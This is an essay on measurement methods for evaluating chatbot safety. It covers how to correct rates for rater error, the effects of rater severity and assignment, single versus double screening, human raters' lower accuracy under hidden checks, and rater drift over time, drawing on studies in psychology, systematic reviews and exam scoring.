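The clinician's errors make the safer chatbot look worse than it is and the riskier one look slightly better. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that imperfect judges generally overstate low rates and understate high ones. The errors cancel out when the true rate is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 13% for this clinician. Most faults in machine-generated text are rarer than that, so false alarms will often inflate their measured rates even when the rater misses a fifth of the real cases.

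Kappa alone doesn't determine these error rates. Two clinicians with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity would have a kappa of about 0.56 on the two chatbots' replies combined if their mistakes were unrelated. If they made some of the same mistakes, they could reach the study's 0.69. More accurate clinicians with fewer mistakes in common could also reach 0.69.

### Correcting the rates

If researchers know the sensitivity and specificity, they can reverse the formula, using a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

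corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the safer chatbot, this is (0.0685 − 0.03) / 0.77 = 5%, and for the riskier one it is (0.1455 − 0.03) / 0.77 = 15%.

The correction restores the size of the gap but not the lost precision. The rough 95% margin is 3.8 points for the uncorrected gap of 7.7 points and 4.9 points for the corrected gap of 10, or about 49% of the gap in both cases. An error-free rater would have needed only about 275 replies from each chatbot, instead of 500, to reach the same relative precision.

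Researchers also have to estimate the two error rates, which adds uncertainty. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with rapid HIV tests. Of 225 pregnant women and girls in a survey, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. A separate validation study had found a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%, and correcting the survey result with these figures lowered the estimate to 2.4%. Its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. The specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. If that person had tested negative, the corrected rate would have been about 5.7%.

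Their formula for the variance of a corrected rate shows where the uncertainty comes from:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* + *t*² × *s*(1 − *s*) / *m* + (1 − *t*)² × *c*(1 − *c*) / *r*] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

Here *p* is the observed rate, *t* the corrected rate, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. The main study has *n* texts, and the validation sample has *m* unsafe and *r* safe ones.

Suppose that, in the invented study, a panel of specialists determines the true status of 100 replies and finds 10 unsafe and 90 safe. Suppose also that the clinician again catches 80% of the unsafe replies and clears 97% of the safe ones. The safer chatbot's corrected rate of unsafe replies is then 5%, with a rough interval from 0 to 10.5%, and the riskier chatbot's is 15%, with an interval from about 8% to 22%. The gap is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of 5.9 points. The researchers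 can be fairly confident about which chatbot is worse, but they know little about how often the safer one gives unsafe advice.

To estimate the safer chatbot's own rate more precisely, the panel should check more safe replies, because most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, even though the panel has already examined 90 of them. To estimate the gap more precisely, it should check more unsafe replies, because false alarms largely cancel and the main limitation is that it has examined only ten unsafe replies. Lee, Zeng and colleagues propose starting with a pilot of about ten texts of each kind, then calculating how to divide the rest. Their method works even if the validation sample has an unusually high share of unsafe replies, provided that the rater's error rates on each kind stay the same. A sample of blatant cases would break that condition, because it would make the clinician's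 sensitivity look too high.

The error rates must also apply to each chatbot. Suppose the clinician catches 90% of the safer chatbot's unsafe replies but only 70% of the riskier one's, because the riskier one phrases bad advice carefully. The observed gap falls to 5.7 points, and a correction that uses the average sensitivity of 80% raises it only to 7.4. Edwards and colleagues recommend separate error rates for each group when they may differ. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly argues that researchers can reuse an automated judge's measured error rates for a new model only if the judge errs in the same way on that model. It also warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

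A second clinician's codes can't be treated as the truth. On the 100 shared replies, the first clinician flagged 8 of the 11 that the second coded unsafe and cleared 86 of the other 89. If the second's codes were all correct, the first would have a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 97%. But this calculation counts the second clinician's mistakes as the first's when they disagree, and counts any mistakes they share as correct.

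### Severity does not average out

Rating more replies reduces random error but not the error from a rater's severity. If one clinician rates both chatbots and scores every reply one point too low on a scale, both averages fall by a point and the difference between them stays the same. If a different clinician rates each chatbot, any difference in the clinicians' severity becomes part of the measured difference between the chatbots.

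With yes-or-no codes, severity changes both error rates, so it doesn't cancel completely even when one clinician rates everything. Take a strict clinician who catches 90% of unsafe replies and clears 92% of safe ones, and a lenient one who catches 65% and clears 99%:

| Observed unsafe rate | Safer chatbot (truly 5%) | Riskier chatbot (truly 15%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict clinician | 12.1% | 20.3% |
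| Lenient clinician | 4.2% | 10.6% |

Either clinician alone would rank the chatbots correctly. But if the strict one rates the safer chatbot and the lenient one rates the riskier, the safer chatbot appears worse, at 12.1% against 10.6%. If the assignments are swapped, the safer chatbot appears better by 16 points. An absolute rate from one rater may also mean little, since the safer chatbot's rate in the table is 12% or 4% depending on the rater.

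*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of these assignments on real expert ratings. Professional translators marked errors in machine translations of 181 documents, with three translators rating every system's version of each document. Riley and colleagues simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings, and checked how often a repeat study would preserve the direction of every significant difference between systems. For English-German, giving all systems' versions of a document to the same translator roughly doubled that rate compared with assigning translations freely. Giving each translator an equal number of translations from every system, but from different documents, helped less, probably because a translator can be strict about one subject and not another.

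In the health study, the equivalent is to have the same clinician rate both chatbots' replies to the same question. Several clinicians can then divide the questions among them, so each reply still needs only one score but the result doesn't depend on one person's severity.

Riley and colleagues also weakly recommend adjusting the scores by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by the spread of that rater's scores. This helped most in studies with poor assignments. It doesn't work when each chatbot has its own rater, because subtracting each rater's average would also remove any real difference between the chatbots.

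### More texts or more raters

Suppose that experts have time to give each chatbot 600 scores on a scale. If single scores have a standard deviation of one point and an ICC of 0.60, the typical error of the chatbot's average depends on how the researchers use those scores:

| Design | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|
| 600 replies, one score each | 0.041 points |
| 300 replies, two scores each | 0.052 points |
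| 200 replies, three scores each | 0.061 points |

A second score on the same reply reduces only the rater's error, while a score on a new reply also reduces the error from sampling replies. If the total number of scores is fixed, giving each reply *k* scores instead of one multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC, the denominator of the Spearman-Brown formula. One score per reply is therefore best for estimating an average when new replies are free and rater severity is under control.

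The translation ratings support this. In the simulations by Riley and colleagues, one rating on each document consistently gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents. Agreement on single documents was also a poor predictor of agreement on the overall ranking of systems. The English-Chinese translators agreed less than the English-German ones when ranking systems on a single document (an average rank correlation of 0.29 against 0.40), but more when ranking them across all the documents they shared (0.85 against 0.69). The study covers only rankings, not the absolute quality of a system, and its raters were experienced professionals.

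Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) appear to contradict this in *Forest vs Tree*, where they conclude that adding raters is often more effective than adding items. They simulated two models that label texts, one of which matched human raters better, and looked for the fewest human labels that would reliably reveal the difference. The simulations drew on five sets of real labels, including judgements of toxicity and chatbot safety, and tried 1 to 500 raters per item.

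The best number of raters per item depended on how they scored the models. When the score was how often a model matched the most common human label, one or two raters worked best for four of the five sets. When it was how closely a model matched the full spread of human opinion, the best number ranged from 40 to 240. More categories also favoured more raters. In simulated data with one category more common than the rest, the best number for matching the most common label rose from 1 with two categories to 10 with five and 80 with twelve.

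Korn and Welty (2026) write in *Building better AI benchmarks* that one, three or five raters per item are often too few, but this warning applies mainly to studies of how opinions vary. A researcher who asks whether a dose is dangerous usually wants the right answer, and rating more replies will help more than adding raters. If the question is whether a reply to a grieving person is tactful, the researcher may want to know how much people differ, which a single rater cannot show.

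Pandita and colleagues did not test their recommendations on newly collected data. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) points out another problem with earlier simulations, which treat labels on different items as independent even though most annotators rate many items. These simulations therefore leave out severity, the error that matters most when one person rates nearly everything.

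Adding raters is also worthwhile when the number of texts is limited, as with a fixed set of 100 test cases, or when a decision depends on each text. A precise average is little help to a team that removes dangerous replies from a product, because the team needs to judge individual replies correctly.

### Trials of single and double review

Researchers who write systematic reviews face the same choice when they screen thousands of abstracts for relevant studies. In the randomized trial *Single reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent relevant studies* (2020), 280 people made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts, with two published reviews as the standard:

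| | Relevant studies kept | Irrelevant studies excluded |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 86.6% | 79.2% |
| Two reviewers | 97.5% | 68.7% |

Two reviewers missed far fewer relevant studies than one but let more irrelevant ones through, which is expected if an abstract stays in whenever either reviewer keeps it. If the reviewers' mistakes had been unrelated, that rule would have kept 98.2% of relevant studies and excluded 62.7% of irrelevant ones. Judging by the actual figures, the reviewers seem to have made some of the same mistakes.

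Experience seems to reduce a single rater's errors. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, a review by Waffenschmidt and colleagues, found that single reviewers missed a median of 5% of studies. The median was 3% for six experienced reviewers and 13% for three with less experience, but an experienced reviewer could still miss up to 21%. Waffenschmidt and colleagues accept single screening by an experienced person as a shortcut for rapid reviews, though not as equivalent to double screening.

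For machine-generated text, the rule for combining two raters' codes matters as much as the decision to have two. With the 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity from before, and unrelated mistakes, the invented study would give:

| A reply counts as unsafe if | Safer chatbot (truly 5%) | Riskier chatbot (truly 15%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only clinician flags it | 6.9% | 14.6% | 7.7 |
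| Either of two clinicians flags it | 10.4% | 19.4% | 9.0 |
| Both of two clinicians flag it | 3.3% | 9.7% | 6.4 |
| At least two of three clinicians flag it | 4.7% | 13.7% | 8.9 |

Counting a flag from either clinician works well for finding dangerous replies, because it catches 96% of them, but it raises the safer chatbot's apparent rate from 6.9% to 10.4%, about twice the true rate. Taking the majority verdict of three clinicians gives the most accurate rates but requires three times as many ratings as using one. All three rules for combining ratings would work less well if the clinicians made the same mistakes.

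A second person also helps with data extraction, which means copying results from published studies into a review. *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 100 participants extracted side effects from reports of clinical trials. Study-level error rates were 65% for drug trials and 60% for other treatments, and cross-checking reduced them to 45% and 40%. In data extraction, a colleague can correct a mistake by pointing to the right answer in the report. Many disagreements about machine-generated text have no right answer to check, so a second expert may do less to resolve them.

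Reducing errors doesn't always change the conclusion. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* describes a comparison by Buscemi and colleagues in which two people who extracted data separately made fewer errors than one person whose work a second person checked. Separate extraction took 49 minutes longer on average, but the combined treatment effects in six meta-analyses hardly differed between the methods.

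## How raters behave when they think nobody is checking

The calculations so far assume that the error of the clinician who works alone is constant. The researchers estimated that error from the overlap sample, when both clinicians knew that someone would compare their scores. If people rate more carefully when they expect a comparison, the kappa of 0.69 reflects their most careful work, and the ratings of the other 900 replies may be less reliable.

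Psychologists tested this in the 1970s with observers who coded children's behaviour. After training, such observers usually worked alone, much as a single rater does. The experiments compared checks the observers knew about with hidden ones.

### The first experiments

Reid (1970), in *Reliability assessment of observation data*, checked observers openly and then led them to think that nobody could check their accuracy. Every observer's accuracy dropped markedly. Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, report that it fell by an average of 25 percentage points between the end of training and the first day of hidden checks. The code had 33 categories and the median observer had trained for only six hours, so the result could apply only to beginners using a difficult rubric.

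Reid and DeMaster (1972), in *The Efficacy of the Spot-Check Procedure in Maintaining the Reliability of Data*, repeated the experiment in a preschool playroom. Two student assistants trained for three weeks, until they agreed on 80% of entries for three days in a row. Reid and DeMaster then told them that they would now watch different children and nobody could check their reliability. In fact, both watched the same child for the last three observations of each day. Agreement fell from 82% on the last day of training to 27% the next day, and stayed between 23% and 42% for the following nine days.

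Two more pairs of observers trained to a lower standard, 70% agreement, and expected the researchers to announce occasional checks. Their average agreement was between 57% and 66% on ordinary days, but 76% and 72% on the two days with announced checks. One day these four observers, who were taking a psychology course, happened to hear a lecture about Reid's earlier experiment and its deception. Their agreement rose nearly to the training standard that day and fell again the next day.

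Three pairs are too few to show how large such a fall usually is. They also don't confirm Reid and DeMaster's suggestion that expecting checks made the fall smaller, because the pairs who expected checks started from a lower standard. The rise on announced days is better evidence because it compares the same people with themselves.

### Telling observers different things about checks

Taplin and Reid ran a larger experiment to test whether observers would stay accurate if they expected checks. They recruited 24 students, but six never mastered the code, which left 18. On each of twelve days, the observers watched a new five-minute stretch of a film of mothers and children, and coded the behaviour of five people in it. The code had 19 categories for what a person did and seven for how others reacted.

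Two graduate students had prepared the correct codes in advance, by coding each stretch separately and then replaying it until they agreed. Accuracy was the share of an observer's entries that matched these codes. Training took four or five days and ended when an observer had averaged at least 70% on two consecutive days. The observers then began what they thought was the real data collection, in three groups of six:

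- The first group expected no further checks.
- The second expected the experimenter to check a random 20% or so of their coding sheets after all the observations were finished.
- The third expected checks only on days that the experimenter would announce, which were the third and sixth.

The researchers in fact scored everyone's work every day. Average accuracy for all 18 observers was:

| Last day of training | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 |
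|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 65% | 67% | 71% | 68% | 57% | 65% | 61% |

Accuracy fell by 16 points overnight, and it fell in all three groups. Taplin and Reid describe accuracy after the drop as fairly stable. It was somewhat worse on the last three days than on the first four, but each day had a new stretch of film, so the later film may have been harder to code.

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but each group had only six people. The published analysis implies that the largest gap between any two groups, averaged over nine days, was about three percentage points, with a margin of error of about four. One kind of instruction could therefore have prevented a good part of the 16-point fall without the experiment detecting it. The experiment does make it unlikely that a warning about random checks keeps observers at the level they reached in training,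 which is what Taplin and Reid had hoped for.

The group with announced checks was significantly more accurate on those two days than on the days around them. The other groups showed no significant rise on the same days, so easier film probably doesn't explain the difference. Researchers who relied on announced checks would have overestimated this group's accuracy.

### How much of the fall came from the end of checking

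When data collection began, the daily coaching ended along with the open checks. During training, the experimenter had sat with the observer while they coded the first two people each day, stopping the film at difficult passages to discuss the code. The observer then coded the other three alone, and only these counted towards the accuracy score. Some of the fall in accuracy may therefore have come from losing the coaching, which would have affected careful observers too.

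The rule for ending training could also have exaggerated the fall, since some observers may have passed on lucky days. This probably explains only a small part of the fall, because the averages on the last two training days were 78% and 81%, well above the required 70%.

Harder film might also explain the 16-point fall. Taplin and Reid measured the complexity of each stretch of film by dividing the number of different codes it needed by the total number of entries. Accuracy was lower for more complex stretches, with a correlation of −0.52. They suggest that observers may pass their training on easy material and then meet behaviour they haven't learned to code. They don't report whether the film was more complex after training than during it, so we don't know whether complexity contributed to the fall.

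A later experiment avoided these problems by mixing open and hidden checks within the same session. Wildman, in *A Comparison of Two Training Procedures for Maintaining Inter-Rater Reliability* (about 1974), trained 16 students in eight pairs to code nine kinds of disruptive behaviour. Each later session had four ten-minute blocks in random order. In two of the blocks the students knew that Wildman was measuring agreement, and in the other two they did not. Agreement averaged 68% in the open blocks and 64% in the hidden ones. The difference was significant but much smaller than in the earlier experiments.

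Wildman's design better isolates the effect of knowing about a check, because the coaching had ended before either kind of block began. Its estimate may still be too low, since students who knew that half of each session was being checked may have stayed alert for the rest, whereas most of Taplin and Reid's observers went a week without any open check. Agreement in Wildman's experiment also rose over time, from 61% in the first two sessions to 69% in the last two, apparently because seven hours of training had not been enough. So accuracy doesn't always fall when training ends, because practice can outweigh any loss of care if raters are still learning.

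### Raters who adapt to their checker

Open checks can also change what raters count as an instance of a category. Romanczyk, Kent and colleagues (1973), in *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data*, had two assessors check the same observers at the same time. The assessors had agreed to score four of the code's nine categories differently, as Wildman (1977) explains in *The Effect of Bias Instructions on the Judgments and Interobserver Agreements*. The observers knew that one assessor was checking them, but not that the other was.

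The observers consistently agreed more with the assessor they knew about. Both assessors were scoring the same behaviour, so greater care alone doesn't explain the difference; the observers had moved towards the known assessor's version of the code. When they didn't know about any check, they agreed substantially less with both assessors. These observers had at least three months of training and experience, and the code was fairly simple, so the effect of hidden checks isn't limited to beginners.

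Romanczyk and colleagues also found that observers recorded less disruptive behaviour than either assessor during hidden checks. If raters of text relax in the same way, they will miss faults, which will bias the results in one direction. If the clinician in the previous section caught only 60% of unsafe replies when unchecked, instead of 80%, the share flagged would fall from 6.9% to 5.9% for the safer chatbot and from 14.6% to 11.6% for the riskier one. Both chatbots would look safer, and the gap between them would shrink from 7.7 percentage points to 5.7.

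Observers may also adapt to whoever trains them. In Taplin and Reid's experiment, a professor and two graduate students each trained six of the observers, and the professor's trainees were less accurate throughout, by roughly four or five points. Taplin and Reid suggest that the professor, who had run the original study of this problem, may have conveyed that he expected accuracy to fall. A simpler explanation is that the two graduate students, unlike the professor, had written the correct codes. If he read the code slightly differently, his trainees would have learned his reading and lost points for it.

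Brief instructions can shift a rater's threshold. In a 1977 experiment, Wildman asked untrained people to judge a specific behaviour on slides, then told some of them to apply a more lenient or a stricter criterion. The instructions changed how often people recorded the behaviour. When those who had recorded it often were told to be stricter, and those who had recorded it rarely were told to be more lenient, their overall rates became more similar, but the number of slides on which they agreed did not change. Similarly, if a lead researcher tells a clinician that they flag too many replies, the raters' totals could match without any better agreement about which replies are unsafe.

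Knowing the purpose of a study may also affect what observers record. Skindrud (1973), in *Field evaluation of observer bias under covert and overt monitoring*, compared five observers who knew which families were in therapy with two who did not. He found no large bias towards the expected result under either open or hidden monitoring, but under open monitoring the informed observers recorded more deviant behaviour in all the families. The uninformed group had only two people, so this difference could have come from personal habit.

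### How shared drift escapes an agreement check

If both raters in a pair move towards each other's reading of the rubric, their agreement can rise while their accuracy falls. Shared drift can begin this way, and unlike a loss of care, it won't show up in a comparison of the two raters' scores.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by DeMaster, Reid and Twentyman (1977), which Wildman describes. Some pairs of observers received feedback on how well they agreed with each other and with a set of correct codes, some received feedback only on their agreement with each other, and some received none. The pairs with full feedback kept improving on both measures, and those with no feedback got worse on both. The pairs with feedback only on their mutual agreement came to agree more with each other and less with the correct codes.

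Like those last pairs, many teams rating machine-generated text try to raise their agreement without correct scores to compare their own with.

Measured agreement also depends on who is paired with whom. In Wildman's earlier experiment, students agreed 70% of the time with their own partner and 62% with members of other pairs, even though all the pairs had trained by the same procedure. The effect of open checks also seemed larger between partners, although that difference was not quite significant. Wildman cites O'Leary and Kent (1973), who found that groups with high internal agreement could differ enough from one another to distort the apparent effect of a treatment. These differences were unstable, so no fixed correction could remove them.

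Wildman had a trainer teach half the pairs while the others taught themselves. Both groups averaged 66% agreement, but the pairs with a trainer recorded significantly more disruptive behaviour, a difference that agreement alone would not have shown.

Kappa has the same blind spot. Suppose that the two clinicians in the invented study score a second sample of 100 replies some weeks after the first. In the meantime, both have stopped treating a missing drug warning as unsafe:

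| | Both unsafe | Split | Neither | Share flagged by each clinician | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 8 | 6 | 86 | 11% | 0.69 |
| Second sample | 5 | 4 | 91 | 7% | 0.69 |

Kappa has not changed, and raw agreement has risen from 94% to 96%, but the clinicians now flag about a third fewer replies. The lower rate suggests rater drift but doesn't prove it, because the second sample might contain fewer unsafe replies. The researchers could check by having the clinicians rescore some of the first sample.

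### What carries over to reading text

Most of these observers were students coding behaviour live or from running film. They had to look, choose among many categories and write, all before the next event. A clinician rating a chatbot's reply can stop, reread it and look up a dose. Some of the errors observers made under time pressure should therefore be rarer in ratings of text.

But raters who work at their own pace can also finish sooner by taking less care. A clinician can skim a long reply, while an observer coding five minutes of film has to sit through all five minutes however carefully they code it. Professional pride may discourage skimming, and clinicians have more of a stake in spotting dangerous advice than students paid $1.50 an hour had in counting hugs and yells. None of the observation experiments measured either influence.

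The size of the fall in percentage points doesn't carry over to the invented study. Observers with more than 20 categories would seldom agree by chance, so their agreement could fall a long way before reaching chance level. In the invented study, chance produces about 80% agreement. A fall of 16 points from 94% would leave the clinicians agreeing less often than chance predicts, which is hardly plausible. But a much smaller fall would still seriously reduce reliability. If raw agreement dropped six points, to 88%, and each clinician still flagged 11% of replies, kappa would drop from 0.69 to 0.39.

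Work on medical records is closer to rating text. In *Assessing the reliability of data* (1984), a technician copied birth information from hospital charts without knowing that anyone planned to study reliability. Several weeks later, the technician repeated the work for 50 charts. The mother's weight on admission matched to within five pounds in 98% of cases. The haematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells, matched to within two points in only 78%, and differed by four or more in 12%. Unchecked work can therefore be much more consistent for one item than for another in the same chart. The study did not compare this with openly checked work, so the technician might have made the same errors with someone watching. Copying a number also takes less judgement than deciding whether advice is safe.

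It is easier to check raters without their knowledge when they score text than when they observe children. A second observer in a classroom is hard to hide, which is why so many of the early checks were open. With text, a second clinician can score the same replies in another building, and the first need never know which replies they share. Researchers who label a batch as the reliability sample reveal the check for no good reason.

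### Training past the standard, and checking without notice

Taplin and Reid suggest training observers well beyond what a study needs, so that they are still good enough after their performance drops. If a study needs 70% and observers are going to lose 16 points, they would have to reach 86% first. Taplin and Reid did not test this, and it assumes that better-trained observers would lose no more than the others did. The observers in the study by Romanczyk and colleagues had months of experience, but they still agreed much less with the assessors when they did not know about the checks. Extra training also can't stop raters from adopting a checker's version of the rubric.

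The most encouraging result comes from *Coding of interactions*, which used a far more intensive programme. Eight people spent 150 hours learning to code young children's behaviour with automated data collectors, then met the project director every week to discuss unusual cases and get feedback. The study found no decline in agreement when checks were hidden rather than open. It had no comparison group, so the long training, the equipment or the weekly meetings could explain the result. The meetings may also have kept the observers in agreement without keeping them accurate.

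Few studies of machine-generated text would have the resources for anything like this. In the invented study, the two clinicians would need about 133 hours between them to each rate all 1,000 replies, so double-scoring everything would be the better choice.

Unannounced checks are much cheaper, and the case for using them to measure agreement is strong. Open checks showed higher agreement than unannounced ones in every experiment that compared the two directly, except the one with 150 hours of training. It is far less certain that unannounced checks also keep raters careful. Taplin and Reid's random-check group knew that someone would examine about a fifth of their sheets, and their accuracy still dropped. However, those checks were due only after all the work was finished, so the observers could not expect to hear about their mistakes in time to correct them. The feedback experiment by DeMaster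 and colleagues suggests that raters may benefit more from learning about their errors while they work, provided that someone compares their scores with a fixed standard and not only with a partner's.

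## How ratings shift over a long task

In the hidden-check experiments, care dropped suddenly once open checking ended. Even a clinician who stays careful can slowly change how they apply the rubric. Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, gives a common definition of rater drift, in which raters unintentionally redefine their scoring criteria over time. Because they don't intend the change, asking them whether their standard has shifted is unlikely to reveal much.

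In the invented study, the overlap sample comes from the start of the job. At the pace assumed earlier, those 100 replies take each clinician between six and seven hours, and the other 900 take one clinician about 60 hours. The kappa of 0.69 therefore measures agreement during roughly the first day of a job that lasts two working weeks.

### Kinds of change

Suppose that a clinician scores five replies from 1 (harmless) to 7 (dangerous) on the first day, and would score the same five differently at the end. The change could take several forms:

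| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Reply D | Reply E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Later, if stricter | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5.0 |
| Later, if using less of the scale | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Later, if less consistent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 4.0 |
| Later, if newly strict about drug warnings | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 4.8 |

A clinician who becomes stricter raises every score but keeps the replies in the same order. One who avoids the ends of the scale scores good and bad replies more alike, which shrinks the measured difference between two chatbots. An inconsistent clinician adds random error, which has the same consequences as low reliability. In the last row, the clinician has begun to penalize missing drug warnings, so only the scores for replies B and D change. This drift makes the chatbot that omits more warnings look worse.

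Fatigue and the influence of the previous text may cause these changes. A tired clinician might miss faults, give more scores near the middle of the scale or rate less consistently.

Park simulated essay scoring to compare the effects of different changes in raters' behavior. Shifts in severity had little effect on how accurately a statistical model sorted the essays into score levels, while changes in the raters' ability to tell the levels apart had a larger effect. But the model estimated each rater's severity and could adjust for it. Most studies of machine-generated text use a single rater's scores without adjustment, so a shift in severity directly changes their results.

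### Drift over days, months and years

*Trends in Classroom Observation Scores* (Casabianca and colleagues, 2015) followed raters who scored the lessons of 458 teachers over two years. The raters' standards changed most in the first days, and the raters never converged on a common level of severity. If clinicians behave the same way, an overlap sample from the first day measures their agreement when their standards are changing fastest.

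Raters also drift during shorter jobs. In a study by Congdon and McQueen (2000), which Park describes, 16 raters scored the work of 8,285 primary school pupils over seven days. Separate estimates for each day showed that severity differed between raters and changed from day to day for individual raters. Park doesn't say how large the changes were, though, and with so many pupils even a small change can be statistically significant.

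Other studies that Park reviews suggest that raters can drift even if they are experts or have been consistent in the past. Myford (1991) found that people judging dramatic performances changed in severity over a month, whatever their expertise. McKinley and Boulet (2004) followed examiners of clinical skills for three months and found that some drifted significantly, even within a group chosen for being stable.

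Harik and colleagues (2009), who also worked with a clinical skills exam, adjusted candidates' scores for the severity of their examiners. According to Park, the adjustment made scores more precise when the severity estimates came from the same period or were one to two months old. Estimates that were five or six months old did not help and could make the scores worse. The invented study would finish well within two months, but its severity estimates would be too old to rely on if a clinician returned half a year later to rate a new version of a chatbot.

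*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) tracked raters of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency both changed over time, so it was difficult, though not impossible, to predict a rater's behaviour from one exam to the next. A rater's good result in last year's study is therefore weak evidence that they can rate alone in this year's.

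Raters sometimes move closer together. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated the severity of essay raters in five successive periods and found that the raters drifted towards the average severity. They worked in groups whose leaders received feedback on severity and passed it on. A clinician who rates 900 replies alone has no group average to move towards. Even in a group, moving towards the average improves accuracy only if the average is about right, as the experiments on shared drift showed.

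### Studies that found little change

Several large studies found that average standards barely changed. *Changes in the severity of marking*, a 2009 report from the University of Bristol, compared markers' scores on a national English writing test with expert marks at five successive checks. Most changes in severity were not significant. On the shorter writing task, new markers began 0.9 marks too strict and experienced markers 0.4. By the fifth check, new markers had become half a mark more lenient, and experienced markers a quarter of a mark.

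That drift brought both groups closer to the correct marks, so drift doesn't always make marking less accurate. It can still make comparisons between pupils unfair, because pupils whose work came early faced stricter markers than those whose work came late. The checks may also make the markers look better than they were, because the markers knew about the checks and could lose their jobs over a poor result.

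Hidden checks avoid that problem. In *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, 5% of the school answers that raters saw already had expert scores but looked no different from the rest. The data covered raters' work an average of 16 days after they began. Their average error did not change meaningfully over time, but individual raters varied considerably from day to day. The study cites a similar result from Leckie and Baird's *Rater effects on essay scoring* (2011), in which novices, experienced raters and team leaders showed similar changes in accuracy over time, but individuals varied significantly.

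This is good evidence against a general loss of accuracy, but weaker evidence against drift in severity, because the study measured the size of each error and not its direction. If a rater starts out one point too high on 16% of answers and ends up one point too low on 16%, the average size of the errors stays at 0.16 points, but the average score falls by 0.32 points.

Individual raters can also drift a lot while the average across many raters stays steady. If 100 raters each drift by about 0.3 points in unrelated directions, their overall average typically moves by only 0.03. With a single rater, the full 0.3 points affect every later score. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* puts the cumulative effect of drift on pupils' results at less than one point, on tests with ranges of 432 to 582 points. The company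 has a commercial interest in this result because it scores such tests. The result is plausible for a programme with many raters, but it is weak evidence about a study with one rater.

The longest follow-up of clinicians also looks reassuring. *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* (Barwick, Urajnik and Moore, 2012) studied 315 practitioners in Ontario, including social workers and psychologists, who rated how well children were functioning. The practitioners scored ten written cases after training, and another ten after one year and after three. On eight scales, their average correlations with reference scores ranged from 0.911 to 0.994 at the start and from 0.885 to 0.995 after a year. For the total score, the correlation was 0.990 at the start, 0.989 after one year and 0.986 after three.

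The practitioners knew these were tests. Tidy written cases are also easier to rate than real ones. Barwick and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reliability on the same instrument was 0.90 for written cases and 0.66 for data from actual cases. All 315 practitioners in the study completed the test after one year, compared with 61% of certified practitioners outside it, so the participants may have been more conscientious than their peers. By the third year, 122 of the 315 had dropped out.

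Correlations are also poor at detecting a change in severity. Each scale had four levels (0, 10, 20 and 30). If a practitioner rated every case one level too high wherever the scale allowed, and the cases were spread evenly over the levels, the correlation with the reference scores would still be 0.94. That is higher than the one-year average of 0.885 for the scale on behaviour towards others. The study therefore shows that trained practitioners could still rank cases correctly a year later, but not whether they had become stricter or more lenient.

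### Changes within a day

In most long-run studies, raters score different work at different times, so a fall in average scores could come from the work instead of the raters. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by having examiners score the same performances at different points in a session (*Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*).

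In a practical exam, 113 third-year medical students moved between stations and performed a clinical task at each. Examiners stayed at one station and scored up to 17 performances in a session, including videos of students that the researchers had placed among the live candidates. Half the examiners saw a given video early and the other half saw it late. On a scale from 6 to 27, videos averaged 19.9 points if they were among the first eight performances and 18.6 if they came later, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.35).

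That is a small effect by the usual convention, but 24% of performances in the exam were close enough to the pass mark for 1.3 points to change the result. The shift also took less than a day.

Yeates and colleagues found no significant trend across all the scores, including those of live students, and they call the result for the videos somewhat tentative. However, scores in the full data fell by 0.06 points with each further performance (p = 0.09). The early and late videos were roughly eight positions apart, so that trend would produce a difference of about half a point, in the same direction as the difference for the videos. The full data may contain too much variation between students to establish an effect of this size.

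Even if the effect is real, other exams might not show it. Yeates and colleagues describe one exam in which scores rose by 0.88% per station, or nearly 9% from start to finish, and another in which they fell by about 3% between the first and last groups. A third showed no general trend, but scores fell at one of its 12 stations, apparently because of a single examiner. None of the three repeated the same performances, so the changes in scores could have come from the students rather than the examiners. Still, researchers can't adjust scores by assuming that raters always become stricter or always become more lenient.

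Fatigue is an obvious explanation for changes within a day, but growing confidence could also cause them. Yeates and colleagues suggest that examiners are reluctant to give low marks while they are unsure of the standard, and grow more confident as they see more candidates. A clinician rating chatbot replies could likewise pass doubtful advice on the first morning and flag it by the afternoon, and rest would not prevent this shift.

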